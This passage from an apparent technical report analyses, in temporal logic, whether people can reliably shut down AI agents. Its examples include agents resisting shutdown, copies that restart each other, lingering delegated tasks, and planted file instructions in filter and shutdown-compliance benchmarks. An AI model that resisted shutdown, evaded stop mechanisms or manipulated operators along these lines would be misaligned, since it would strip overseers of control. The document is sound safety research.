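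The usefulness scores don't resolve Thorstad's concern, because they compare a model's work only with the best it could have done before the shutdown time it chose. In one of the training prompts, the best analysis scores 5 with an early shutdown and 9 with a late one. A model that produced each of these analyses half the time would be perfectly useful by this measure, but its average score would be 7 instead of 9. Cullen and colleagues concede that the expected score is closer to what people usually mean by usefulness. They don't use it because an agent that maximised it would prefer to be shut down later, and might then resist shutdown.

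The loss in expected score is smaller in one test prompt, where early and late shutdown are both possible whatever the model does. Paying to make a late shutdown more likely would raise the model's expected score from 5.10 to 5.50. A model that behaves as intended refuses to pay and gives up about 7% of the score it could have expected. The loss would be larger in tasks where running for longer mattered more.

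A developer who trains an agent this way still has to build a way to stop it. Thornley expects that POST agents could sometimes resist shutdown by accident, and recommends several independent shutdown mechanisms as a safeguard. In the console example, the training might remove one motive for moving to Stray, but the move would still be possible, and an agent might make it because the other machine was faster.

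## Would the stop still work when it is needed?

A proof of AG EF off depends on which states the modeller labels "off". If she labels every state in which the agent's main process has ended, she may prove that people can always end that process, but other work the agent started may continue.

### What "off" has to mean

Lu explains in *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) that the effects of an agent's actions can continue after it is stopped. The agent may have launched a program that runs on its own, delegated work to another agent or scheduled a task for later. It may have saved instructions or changed settings that still affect other programs. Stopping the agent may even trigger a new task, if a program is set to start one when it no longer receives a regular signal from the agent. A shutdown also won't necessarily undo changes the agent has made to another organisation's system or retrieve information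 it has sent out.

Each of these possibilities gives a condition that a state should meet before a modeller labels it "off".

| What a stop can miss | Condition on "off" |
|---|---|
| Programs the agent launched, and work it delegated | Nothing that traces back to the agent is running |
| Scheduled tasks | No task of the agent's is waiting to start |
| Saved instructions and changed settings | Nothing the agent stored can restart the work |
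| Tasks that the agent's silence would trigger | No such trigger is active |
| Access the agent held or passed on | Its permissions no longer work anywhere |
| Effects beyond the evaluator's control | None, because these belong under "harm" instead |

Most of these conditions concern what could happen after the stop, so a designer can test them with a formula. It needs the operator W, short for "weak until". A[φ W ψ] means that on every path, φ stays true until ψ becomes true, or forever if ψ never does. The ordinary U would require ψ to become true at some point. If "restart" labels the states in which people have just restarted the system, then

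AG (off → A[off W restart])

means that once the system is off, it stays off unless people restart it. A checker without W can look for a violation instead, using not E[not-restart U (not-off and not-restart)]. This means that no path reaches a state where the system is running again before anyone has restarted it.

In the console example, the operator's restart leads straight from Stopped to Linked. Labels belong to states, not steps, so the modeller has to add a state called Restarted between the two to mark the restart. If a scheduled task can also wake the agent, that step bypasses Restarted and the formula is false. She should then split Stopped into two states, one with a task pending and one without, and label only the second "off". Checking the formula won't reveal a scheduled task that she left out of the model.

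The order of the steps can matter too. In the regular signal example, somebody has to disable the waiting task before stopping the agent. AG EF off is true if the right order exists, even if an operator who presses stop first triggers the task. Lu's remedy is to have a shutdown controller work through the steps in order. The test environment records all the work each agent starts or delegates, and the agents can't alter this record. The controller uses it to cancel tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. If the record is incomplete, the controller may have to interrupt unrelated work too.

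*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a simple failure in which someone terminates a supervisor agent but its sub-agents keep running, with no one seeing or governing them. The framework recommends that interrupting a parent agent also interrupt the agents below it.

According to *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), a system may acknowledge a cancellation while a queued message, a delegated credential or a scheduled trigger can still take effect, so an acknowledgement doesn't prove a stop either. The paper's scheme withdraws an authorisation in two stages. A central ledger first stops issuing permissions under it, and then each outside service puts up its own barrier. A request that already had permission can still go through between the two stages, so the scheme issues a certificate only when every barrier is up and every late request is accounted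 for.

Even then, the certificate means only that nothing new can happen under that one authorisation. Processes may still be running, earlier effects remain, and work under a different authorisation may continue. A designer could label such a state "revoked", but AG EF revoked is a weaker claim than AG EF off.

Where people intervene also affects what they stop. *The Law of Stop* (2026) lists six places where someone could halt a running agentic system. Halting the servers that run the model, for example, stops the model from answering, but the program calling it keeps running, as do the tool calls that program has already issued. The EU's AI Act requires the system to come to a halt "in a safe state", and whether it does depends on where the stop acts and what it preserves.

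The same paper notes that under SB 1047, a bill proposed in California, a full shutdown meant stopping the model and its training, along with any derivatives the developer controlled. If a designer used that definition for "off", she could prove AG EF off even for a system with a copy running beyond the developer's control. In the console example, she would label Stray "off".

Someone also has to be able to tell whether a real system is off. Lu proposes an independent verifier that looks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access after each shutdown. Checking for these is often easier than understanding what the agent was doing, but the verifier confirms only the conditions it checks. If a designer defines "off" by conditions that nobody can check, the proof can't be confirmed in practice.

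### Two copies that restart each other

Suppose two copies of an agent run on separate machines, and each restarts the other if it stops. The operator can stop either copy, but only one at a time. The copy still running always restarts the other before she can send a second command. The labels "off1" and "off2" mark the states in which copy 1 and copy 2, respectively, are off.

| State | Allowed steps | EF off1 | EF off2 | EF (off1 and off2) |
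|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both running | stay; stop copy 1; stop copy 2 | true | true | false |
| Only copy 1 running | copy 1 restarts copy 2 | true | true | false |
| Only copy 2 running | copy 2 restarts copy 1 | true | true | false |

AG (EF off1 and EF off2) is therefore true, but AG EF (off1 and off2) is false. The operator can always stop either copy but can never get both off at the same time, so the agent can't be stopped. The first formula allows each copy to stop on a different path, while the second requires a single state in which both are off. A designer who verified each copy in a separate model would miss the problem, because each model would contain a working stop.

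When there are more than two copies, the designer has to check that all of them can be off at the same time, because checking every pair isn't enough. Suppose the operator can stop any two of three copies, but the third restarts both before the operator can stop it. Any two copies can then be off together, but all three never are.

Checking that a stopped system stays off would also have revealed the problem. When the operator stops copy 1, copy 2 turns it back on without any person restarting it, so AG (off1 → A[off1 W restart]) is false.

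One repair is a command that reaches both copies at once. Another is to remove their permission to restart each other, so that the operator can stop them one by one. Giving her a faster console is less reliable. The property AG EF (off1 and off2) would hold if she could stop both copies before one restarted the other even once in a thousand attempts, but a copy trying to prevent the stop could act faster.

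### Stopping before the harm

A complete stop can still come too late. A designer can use a time budget to rule that out, but she can also do it without any clocks by requiring a path on which the stop comes before the harm:

AG (not-harm → E[not-harm U off]).

The property means that from every reachable state in which no harm has occurred yet, some path leads to a stop without any harm on the way.

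Suppose the agent in the console example can start sending confidential files to a public website. The transfer uses the whole connection, so no stop command gets through until the files have been sent.

| State | Labels | Allowed steps | EF off | E[not-harm U off] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked | none | Linked, Sending, Stopped | true | true |
| Sending | none | Published | true | false |
| Published | harm | Published, Stopped late | true | false |
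| Stopped | off | Stopped, Linked | true | true |
| Stopped late | off, harm | Stopped late | true | true |

AG EF off is true of this model because the operator can still stop the agent after it has published the files. The new formula is false because of the state Sending, where no harm has occurred yet but the only route to a stop passes through Published. Published doesn't violate the formula, because the condition "not-harm" limits the requirement to states where harm hasn't yet occurred.

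The designer could fix this by adding a separate line for stop commands, which creates a step from Sending to Stopped. If a supervisor can forbid transfers, it could instead keep the agent from entering Sending.

The formula doesn't guarantee that the operator can prevent the harm. If the agent could publish the files in a single step from Linked, the formula would still be true there, because the operator might press stop first. A stricter requirement, written in alternating-time temporal logic, is that the operator has a strategy for reaching a stop before any harm, whatever the agent does. An agent that can do harm in one step fails this test if it can move before the operator does. The designer then has to slow it down, for example by holding every outgoing file until a person has had time to object.

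### A stop that stays safe

Harm can also occur after the stop. Suppose an agent controls the cooling of a chemical tank, and stopping the agent also stops the pumps. The operator can reach "off" before any harm occurs, so the last formula is true, but the tank overheats once the pumps stop.

Robots have the same problem. A common safety requirement, called passive safety, is that a mobile robot should be standing still if a collision happens. But according to *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016), a robot that meets this requirement may still "go kamikaze and stop in unsafe places", where an approaching vehicle cannot avoid it.

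A designer can require that no harm follow the stop unless people restart the system:

AG (not-harm → E[not-harm U (off and A[not-harm W restart])]).

The part in the inner brackets describes a safe stop, in which the system is off and, on every path from there, no harm occurs unless people restart it first. The exception for restarts is necessary because a restarted agent can presumably do harm again. Without the exception, almost any system that people had reason to restart would fail the check.

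The stronger formula also closes a small gap in the earlier one. E[not-harm U off] requires every state before the stop to be free of harm, but not the off state itself. If cutting the power to a machine also cuts the power to a patient's ventilator, the first off state may already be a harm state. The stronger formula excludes such a stop.

| Design of the cooling system | AG EF off | No harm before the stop | No harm before or after the stop |
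|---|---|---|---|
| The stop works only after the tank overheats | true | false | false |
| The stop works at once but also stops the pumps | true | true | false |
| A backup controller takes over before the agent stops | true | true | true |

Lu recommends the design in the last row for any service that has to continue, with a trusted replacement taking over before the agent stops.

To check the stronger formula, a model checker first searches backwards from the harm states to find every state from which harm could occur without a restart. The off states it does not find are the safe stops. A second backward search, from the safe stops through harm-free states, finds every state from which the operator can reach one. If the model is simplified, the route to the stop must use only must-steps, but the search for later harm must include every step the real system might take.

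The designer also has to define "harm" carefully. If the label covers any damage to the tank, and the model allows lightning to strike it, no stop counts as safe. The label should cover only damage that the system causes or is there to prevent. "Restart" needs the same care, because if it covers restarts by the agent's own programs, a stop that lasts one second could count as safe.

### Points of no return

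A system can be in a state that is not yet harmful but from which nobody can prevent harm. Control theorists have studied such states for decades, because a heavy or fast-moving machine takes time to stop after it receives the command.

One of their tools is the viability kernel, which *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) takes from a 1991 work by Aubin. For a set K of acceptable states, the kernel contains every state in K from which at least one future course of the system stays in K forever. In the paper's example, a lake beside some farms must not fill with algae, and the farmers must be able to make a living. Outside the kernel, either the lake or the farmers' livelihood will eventually fail even under the strictest controls, although both may still look healthy.

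Roboticists have a closely related term, the inevitable collision state, which *Inevitable collision states* defines as a state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever path the robot follows.

Both ideas have exact counterparts in CTL. If K is the set of harm-free states, the viability kernel is the set of states where EG not-harm is true, meaning that some path stays free of harm forever. An inevitable collision state is one where AF collision is true. The two fit together because "not EG not-harm" is the same as "AF harm". A point of no return is a state where

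not-harm and AF harm

is true, so harm hasn't occurred yet but occurs on every path. No button can help from then on.

*The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a robotic vehicle driving at 100 km/h towards a wall 2 metres away. At low speeds, a collision is inevitable from few states other than those in which one has already occurred, but at higher speeds it is inevitable from far more. A vehicle that can only brake, and slows by 8 metres per second each second, needs about half a metre to stop from 10 km/h but about 48 metres from 100 km/h.

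The point of no return usually comes earlier for people than for the machine. If a remote operator's command takes one second to arrive, a vehicle at 100 km/h covers another 28 metres in that time, so she has to press stop at least 76 metres from the wall. Between 76 and 48 metres, an on-board computer could still prevent the crash, but she couldn't.

The distance to danger can therefore mislead. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that a robot may already be unsafe when a moving obstacle is still far away. It describes a function whose sign shows whether the robot can still avoid a collision, so that a controller can intervene while recovery is possible. A designer could similarly compute the states from which an AI agent can still reach a safe stop, and alert people or halt the agent before it leaves those states.

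### Reaching safety and staying there

*From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) uses the control theory term "capture basin" for the set of states from which a system can reach a target without leaving the acceptable states. If the target is "off", the acceptable states are the harm-free ones, and every off state is harm-free, then the capture basin is the set of states where E[not-harm U off] is true.

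The capture basin and the viability kernel can differ. If an agent in Stray never did any harm, Stray would be in the kernel but not in the basin, because the operator couldn't stop the agent there. A designer who cares only about harm could check AG (not-harm → EG not-harm) instead, and Stray would pass. But she would then be relying on an accurate model of what a runaway agent does.

In the same paper's illustration, ducklings have to swim to stay out of trouble, but they can rest in their nest forever. A safe stop is like the nest because people don't have to keep doing the right thing after they reach it. If a stop leaves an operator steering by hand, safety still depends on how well she steers.

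*Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) gives a method for computing the kernel when there are finitely many states and actions. Much as a checker does for AG, the method starts with every action that doesn't cause immediate failure, then repeatedly removes actions that lead outside the remaining states, along with any states that have no actions left. According to *The method of characteristics revisited*, if no state is safe forever, then under suitable conditions some states allow the longest time before failure, and that time is finite, so people can never have longer than that to act.

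These definitions let one controller choose the whole course of events, as EF does. The robust viability kernel in *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017) is stricter, because it requires a single strategy that works in every scenario the model allows. To check whether people can stop an uncooperative agent from causing harm, a designer needs a definition like this one, with the agent's possible behaviours included among the scenarios.

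Finding the boundary exactly is hard even for robots. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* reports that most approximations are either overly cautious or fail to give a proper guarantee, and that ensuring safety forever is impossible in general, though the paper's own method does so in two special cases. A collision is also much easier to define than most of the harm an AI agent could do. If the boundary is uncertain, it is safer to place people's last chance to intervene too early than too late.

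### When the emergency disables the stop

A stop that almost always works may still fail in the emergencies people installed it for. Suppose the connection to a console works 99.9% of the time, and emergencies take up 0.1% of the time. The connection could then fail throughout every emergency and at no other time. If emergencies took up 1% of the time, the same average would still allow it to fail for a tenth of that time. The important measure is how often the stop works when people need it, and the overall average only weakly limits that.

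Engineers call it a "common-cause failure" when one event disables several things at once. Such failures can make backups much less useful than they appear. If two stops fail independently, each one time in 100, both fail one time in 10,000. But if both depend on a power supply that fails one time in 200, they fail together at least one time in 200, or at least 50 times as often.

An AI agent may itself cause the emergency. If it breaks into its operator's network, as OpenAI's agents did with an internal service before the July 2026 incident, people have reason both to stop it and to doubt that a stop command sent over that network will work. An agent that obtains an administrator's password might be able to disable the console, the backup console and the power controls together.

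A transition system doesn't require failures to be independent, since it can include a path on which everything fails at once. The usual mistake is to include a recovery that may not always be possible. A modeller who has seen the connection come back many times adds a step from Unlinked to Linked, but those recoveries may all have followed ordinary faults. If the agent has taken over the network, the real system may have no such step.

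To find these cases, the designer can list the events that would make people want to stop the agent. For each event, she adds a state to the model in which the event has happened, and leaves out every step the event would block. She then checks that a safe stop is still reachable from each new state. The earlier test for stops that are true by construction removes dependencies one at a time, which isn't enough here because a single event may remove several.

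### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. A sensor on the left side had begun giving false readings of the wing's angle to the oncoming air. An automatic function called MCAS reacted by tilting the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, which pushed the nose down.

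The pilots had a way to stop MCAS. According to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), moving either of two switches to CUTOUT removes power from the motor that moves the stabiliser. Neither MCAS nor the pilots' own electric switches can then move the stabiliser, so the pilots have to turn a wheel by hand.

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019) gives this sequence. Stabiliser position is in cockpit units, and a lower number means the stabiliser pushes the nose further down.

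| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | An automatic command starts moving the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units |
| 05:40:12 | The pilots' electric switches move it up to 2.4 |
| 05:40:20 | A second automatic command moves it to 0.4 |
| 05:40:28 | The pilots' electric switches start bringing it back to 2.3 |
| 05:40:35 | The first officer calls for the cutout, and the captain agrees |
| 05:40:41 | A third automatic command has no effect on the stabiliser |
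| 05:41:54 | The first officer, trying to trim by hand, reports that it isn't working |
| 05:43:11 | Two brief electric inputs move the stabiliser from 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 05:43:20 | Another automatic command moves it to 1.0, and the nose drops |

The cutout stopped MCAS, since the third command had no effect. But it left the stabiliser in a bad position, with only the wheel to correct it. The electric inputs at 05:43:11 imply that the motor had power again, because the flight recorder registers such inputs only when both switches are in the normal position (Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, *Interim report*, 2020).

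The interim report also describes tests of the wheel in a training simulator. Investigators set the stabiliser to 2.5 units, close to its position when the crew tried the wheel. At 220 knots, they could barely move the wheel and didn't complete one turn. At 250 and 300 knots, they couldn't move it at all. The report estimates that the crew needed about 40 turns to return the stabiliser to neutral.

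Those were judgements by the people turning the wheel, but later tests on a Boeing rig in Seattle also measured the force. An aircraft is "out of trim" by however far its stabiliser is from the position that lets the aircraft fly level without any force on the controls.

| Condition on the rig | Force on the wheel | Investigators' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| On the ground | 9.3 lb | easy |
| 250 knots, in trim | 15 lb | possible with one hand |
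| 340 knots, in trim | 21 lb | much harder; 15 turns would be tiring |
| 340 knots, 1.5 units out of trim | 30 to 40 lb | impossible with one hand, awkward with two |

The accident aircraft was about 2.5 units out of trim at 340 knots. The rig was limited to 1.5 units, so these tests didn't measure the force the first officer faced. The investigators agreed that the wheel would be even harder to turn outside the normal operating range, as in the accident. They took the first officer's "not working" to mean "hard to move".

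The false sensor readings also contributed to the speed. According to the interim report, they led the flight computer to underestimate the altitude, so it didn't reduce thrust after take-off. It then stopped sending valid thrust targets, and the engines stayed at take-off thrust. A single faulty sensor therefore created the need for the cutout and helped cause the speed at which the wheel was hardest to turn.

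The crew could have reduced the thrust themselves. In BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, the French air accident investigators agree with their Ethiopian colleagues about the role of MCAS, but argue that the final report includes too little about the crew's actions. They list the captain's failure to reduce thrust as a contributing factor and write that, together with insufficient use of the electric trim, it made the forces on the control column and the wheel "unmanageable". The two bodies weigh the crew's actions differently, but on either account the wheel was a poor backup at high speed with the stabiliser so far out of position.

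If "off" meant only that MCAS could no longer move the stabiliser, AG EF off could have been true throughout the flight. That would not show that the cutout was a safe stop. In one simulator session, with the stabiliser at 2.3 units and the switches at CUTOUT, a pilot tried to return and land using only the control column and thrust levers, and failed. On that evidence, harm could follow the stop even if nobody restored power.

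The pilots apparently did restore it, and then came the final dive. The formula for a safe stop doesn't cover what happens after a restart, so a designer who looked only at this path would attribute the crash to the restart. But people may undo a stop because it has left them in a situation they can't manage, which is another reason for the designer to check what happens if the system stays off.

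The pilots may have had a better option earlier. The final report notes that they could stop or reverse an MCAS command at any time with their electric switches. If they had used these to bring the stabiliser back to a normal position before cutting the power, they would have had little need of the wheel. The order of the steps mattered, as it does for the task that waits for an agent's signal, and the crew had to work out the right order with several alarms going off.

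A modeller who drew the hand wheel as a step from "power cut" to "stabiliser corrected" would have treated that step as a must-step. In the simulator, whether the wheel could correct the stabiliser depended on the aircraft's speed and how far out of trim it was. A test on the ground would have missed this, because the wheel worked there.

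## What has been verified or tested on AI agents?

Engineers used CTL to check whether people can always get a machine back to a given state long before language-model agents existed. Most of this work concerned user interfaces. Abowd (1996) describes a prototype that translates a designer's table of interface states and user actions into input for SMV, the model checker that preceded NuSMV. Designers could already simulate such an interface, but the model checker covers every sequence of actions, including those nobody thinks to try.

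### Interfaces that let the user get back

Campos and Harrison (2009), in *Interaction engineering using the IVY tool*, present a method that searches a design exhaustively for features that fail a set of standard properties. They applied it to a syringe pump, which delivers medication according to a prescription that someone enters with a small screen and several buttons. As Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu report in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (2013), a review of the field, the model had 54 interface states. For each pair X and Y, Campos and Harrison checked the formula

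AG (X → EF Y),

which means that whenever the interface is in X, some path still leads to Y. Every formula was true.

There are 2,862 ordered pairs of different states, but 54 formulas would have been enough. The interface is always in one of the 54 states, so all the formulas with the same Y together are equivalent to AG EF Y. With "off" in place of Y, this is the shutdown formula. The advantage of checking each pair separately is that a failure identifies the state where the user gets stuck.

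Bolton and colleagues paraphrase the formula as meaning that the interface "will be" in state Y at some point, a mistake even specialists can easily make. The formula means only that the interface can reach Y. Their paraphrase describes AG (X → AF Y), which is a much stronger claim.

A designer can also use CTL to check for an undo. If v labels the states in which a setting has a certain value, AG (v → AX EX v) means that from any of those states, whatever happens next, one further step can restore the value. But Abowd notes that real undo belongs to the application rather than to the dialogue between the user and the interface. For example, a nurse can return to a pump's previous screen, but that doesn't take back a dose already given.

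These checks also leave out the person using the interface. In another study in the review, researchers checked whether the top line of an infusion pump's display showed one of three messages exactly when the pump was delivering medication. The check failed because pressing a function key during delivery could replace the message. A nurse looking at the display might not have known there was a delivery to stop.

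People may also expect an option that the system has removed. Bolton and colleagues describe a telephone network that lets callers put each other on hold, but not an emergency number. Someone who puts a friend on hold to call for help then can't switch back to pass on instructions. A model checker can find such a case if the model includes what the caller believes she can do.

The method has also been used on more critical systems. *Formal Verification of a Space System's User Interface with the IVY workbench*, by Campos, Sousa and colleagues, describes a model of an aerospace system's interface built from its operations manual. A proof about such a model applies to the real interface only where the manual is accurate. According to Bolton and colleagues, interface designers don't usually build formal models, and they find temporal logic formulas hard to write correctly.

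### What researchers check on language-model agents

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. Thirteen of the studies use temporal logic as their formal basis, more than use any other formal method, and LTL is the main specification language. The review lists CTL as another option, but its section on specification techniques discusses only LTL and its relatives, planning languages and written principles.

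Under one approach, a plan is a finite sequence of actions, and it is safe if that sequence satisfies a given temporal logic formula. This works for rules such as "authenticate before reading the data", but not for AG EF off (shutdown always remains possible), which also depends on steps that could have been taken but weren't.

*AgentVerify* (2026), a preprint without peer review, provides 23 LTL templates for rules about an agent's use of memory, tools and human approval. One forbids the agent to delete something and then send an email. Another requires a human to confirm every critical action within k steps. As written, this rule allows the confirmation to come after the action, which is too late if nobody can undo the action. The description of the method prints ten of the templates, and none of them requires that it be possible to stop the agent. The tool can pause an agent when it detects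 a violation, which relies on a working stop mechanism, but it doesn't check that there is one.

The tool AgentProof comes closer to what checking AG EF off would need. According to Dantas and colleagues, it extracts a graph of an agent's workflow from any of four common frameworks and checks the graph before the agent runs. This takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. Of 18 workflows, 55% failed a policy requiring a human checkpoint. A model checker could test AG EF off on the same graphs about as quickly if they showed where people can stop the workflow. But many agents decide what to do next while running, and a graph extracted beforehand doesn't contain those decisions.

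Translating a requirement into a formula is another obstacle. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated English descriptions into a formal planning language. Its output was grammatical 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The test used planning problems rather than temporal logic, but several of the translators in the survey produce LTL. These cannot translate "people can always stop the agent" correctly, because the sentence means AG EF off, and no LTL formula is equivalent to that.

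As of early October 2026, two searches of the preprint server arXiv had found no published check of AG EF off, or of an equivalent stop property, on an AI agent. These searches can't rule out a check that a company kept private or that researchers described in other terms. The survey by Dantas and colleagues isn't exhaustive either, since they repeated their search and found ten apparently eligible studies that the original had missed.

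The closest published results each cover only part of the problem. Onderka and Ratschan checked a formula of this form on a microcontroller program, not an AI agent. Moon and Varshney proved containment for an agent framework, but their proof doesn't establish that a stop is reachable.

### A filter with a HALT action

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) describes a filter that permits or blocks each of an agent's tool calls. The paper gives an upper bound on the probability that the agent does irreversible harm within a fixed number of calls. The bound holds for any agent behind the filter, so a developer can switch to a new language model without recalculating it, as long as the tools, permissions and definition of harm stay the same.

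An agent's transcript can grow indefinitely, so Baheri and Wei replace it with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent can write files and whether an irreversible call has happened. Each combination of answers is a state. The possible actions are the types of tool call, plus HALT, which hands control to a human and ends the run. They make four assumptions:

- The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on anything earlier in the transcript.
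- Once harm has occurred, nothing can undo it.
- HALT always succeeds from a state in which no harm has occurred.
- The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever agent takes it.

Let Vₖ(s) be the highest probability of harm within k steps that any permitted behaviour can produce from state s. It is always 1 in a harmful state and 0 after HALT. In other states, V₀(s) is 0 and

Vₖ(s) = max Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₖ₋₁(s′),

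where the maximum is over the permitted actions a and the sum is over the possible next states s′. The calculation works backwards from the harmful states, much as the search for EF off works backwards from the off states. Because it takes the worst permitted action at every step, the result holds even for an agent that is trying to do harm.

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs. They then use the worst probabilities whose total difference from the estimates is at most

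β = √((2/n) ln((2ᵐ − 2)R/δ)).

Here n is the number of times the logs must show the action in that state, m is the number of possible outcomes, R is the number of state-action pairs with uncertain outcomes, and δ is the accepted chance that the logs are misleading. For example, with n = 4,000, m = 2, R = 100 and δ = 0.05, β is about 0.064, so each of the two probabilities may be off by about 0.03.

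If the logs contain fewer than n cases, the calculation allows any probabilities. The filter can therefore block a dangerous action that has never appeared in the logs. But an engineer has to list every possible outcome of each action beforehand. The guarantee fails if she omits one, just as a proof of AG EF off can fail if the model lacks a step.

Baheri and Wei build the filter by permitting every action and then forbidding one at a time, preferring those the task rarely needs, until the calculated risk is within the budget. The procedure always finds a filter because forbidding everything except HALT brings the calculated risk to zero, but an agent limited to HALT can't do any work.

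### How the filter performed

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a small grid with known probabilities, so they could compare the calculated limit with the true risk. One filter, built from 12,000 logged runs, had a calculated limit of 7.2% and a true worst-case risk of 0.9%. They repeated the test with 100 sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk was below the calculated limit every time. The drawback of this caution was that the first filter forbade about half of the available state-action pairs.

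Baheri and Wei then built a simulated file system with five tools besides HALT. The agent had to change a protected file after getting confirmation. The logs came from a competent scripted agent that never acted dangerously. A simpler filter, which treated the estimated probabilities as exact, calculated a risk of zero because the logs contained no harm. An adversarial agent behind that filter caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter prevented this while forbidding only 4.2% of the state-action pairs.

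Finally, they put seven agents behind this filter: the scripted one, and three small Qwen2.5 language models at two settings each. Each agent did 150 runs, 39 of which included a file with a planted instruction to delete and send out production logs. The table gives the results for four of the seven agents, as percentages of runs.

| Agent | Harm without filter | Harm with filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
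|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 0 | 0 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 78.7 | 0 | 3.3 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 20.7 | 0 | 55.3 | 55.3 |

No agent caused harm in the 1,050 filtered runs. With 95% confidence, the average rate of harm is below 0.29% and the rate for each agent is below 2%. The middle model became more useful with the filter, because after the filter blocked a premature action, the model went back and asked for the confirmation it had skipped.

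This is a good result for a narrow setting, since runs ended after at most ten tool calls and the models were much smaller than the ones companies deploy today. Filters can do worse on more realistic tasks. Dantas and colleagues cite a study of customer-service agents in which 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they found other unsafe routes.

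The guarantee can also weaken if the yes-or-no facts leave out relevant information. If earlier parts of the transcript can shift the next-state probabilities by a total of η, the limit on the risk may rise by up to Tη/2 over T steps. With T = 10 and η = 0.01, that is up to 5 percentage points, the entire risk budget in the file-system test. Baheri and Wei check the logs for such effects, but they stress that these checks can reveal an inadequate set of facts and cannot prove that a set is adequate.

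### What HALT takes for granted

Assuming that HALT always succeeds is close to adding a transition to Stopped from every state. If "off" labels the state after HALT, AG (not-harm → EX off) is then true of the model by construction, so the experiments provide no evidence for it. In the simulated file system, HALT only ends the run. On a real machine, it would also have to handle the delegated work and scheduled tasks that Lu's coordinated shutdown covers.

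The guarantee would weaken if HALT itself could do damage. Suppose halting from the starting state corrupts an important database one time in 100. Every filter has to permit HALT, so no filter, even one that permits nothing else, could bring the calculated risk below 1% or meet a stricter budget.

The agent chooses HALT, or the software around the agent imposes it after blocking several calls in a row, so HALT also isn't a human stop. The model has no step in which an operator interrupts an agent that is doing something the filter permits. To prove AG EF off, a designer would have to add the operator, her means of giving the command, and anything that could prevent her from using it.

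### Do agents stop when people ask them to?

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tests how seven language models respond to a request to stop. Each model receives a recording of an agent at work, cut off partway through and followed by a shutdown request from a trusted operator. The model can have the request's digital signature checked before responding.

The tests used 50 tasks or recorded sessions from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), Terminal-Bench 2 (working at a command line) and SWE-chat (real sessions between developers and coding agents). The 63,000 tests covered six versions of the request and ten positions in each recording. Overall, the models failed to comply most often on Terminal-Bench 2, in 3.6% of tests, compared with 1.4% for SWE-chat and 0.8% for SWE-bench Verified.

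In a separate experiment, they removed the signature check and sent the requests as plain text. They also planted requests in files and query results that the agents read while working. Obeying these planted requests would be a mistake. The first three columns of figures below are percentages of non-compliance when the signature check was available. The fourth is the percentage without the check, on Terminal-Bench, and the last is the number of planted requests that the model obeyed.

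| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no check | Planted requests obeyed, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 47.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 29.1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 12 |
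| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 1 |

A model that readily obeys its operator may also obey a stranger if it can't check who sent a request. Gemini almost always stopped for the operator but also stopped for 26 of the 32 planted requests. Qwen ignored all the planted requests but also nearly half of the operator's. A signature check helps but doesn't solve the problem, since about 61% of the non-compliant responses in SWE-chat came after the model had received confirmation that the request was authentic.

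The zeros in the table don't rule out occasional failures. Each is based on 3,000 responses, but these come from only 50 tasks or sessions, and responses within a session are likely to be similar. If each session counts as one test, zero failures in 50 tests is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with failures in almost 6% of sessions.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation. Their average estimate was 0.948 for SWE-bench and 0.975 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.788 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.807 for real deployment transcripts. The low rates on SWE-chat are therefore somewhat better evidence about ordinary use than those on the benchmarks.

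The tests measure how an agent replies to a request to stop. Biyani and colleagues note that a reply agreeing to stop doesn't establish that any process has ended for good. The tests also don't cover whether an agent would try to keep people from making the request, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score.

### Which step the tests inform

In the console example, these results are relevant to the step from Linked to Stopped, but only if the agent can ignore the stop command. A designer can represent this by adding a state called Asked, in which the operator has given the command and the agent hasn't yet responded. The system then goes from Asked to Stopped if the agent complies, or back to Linked if it doesn't.

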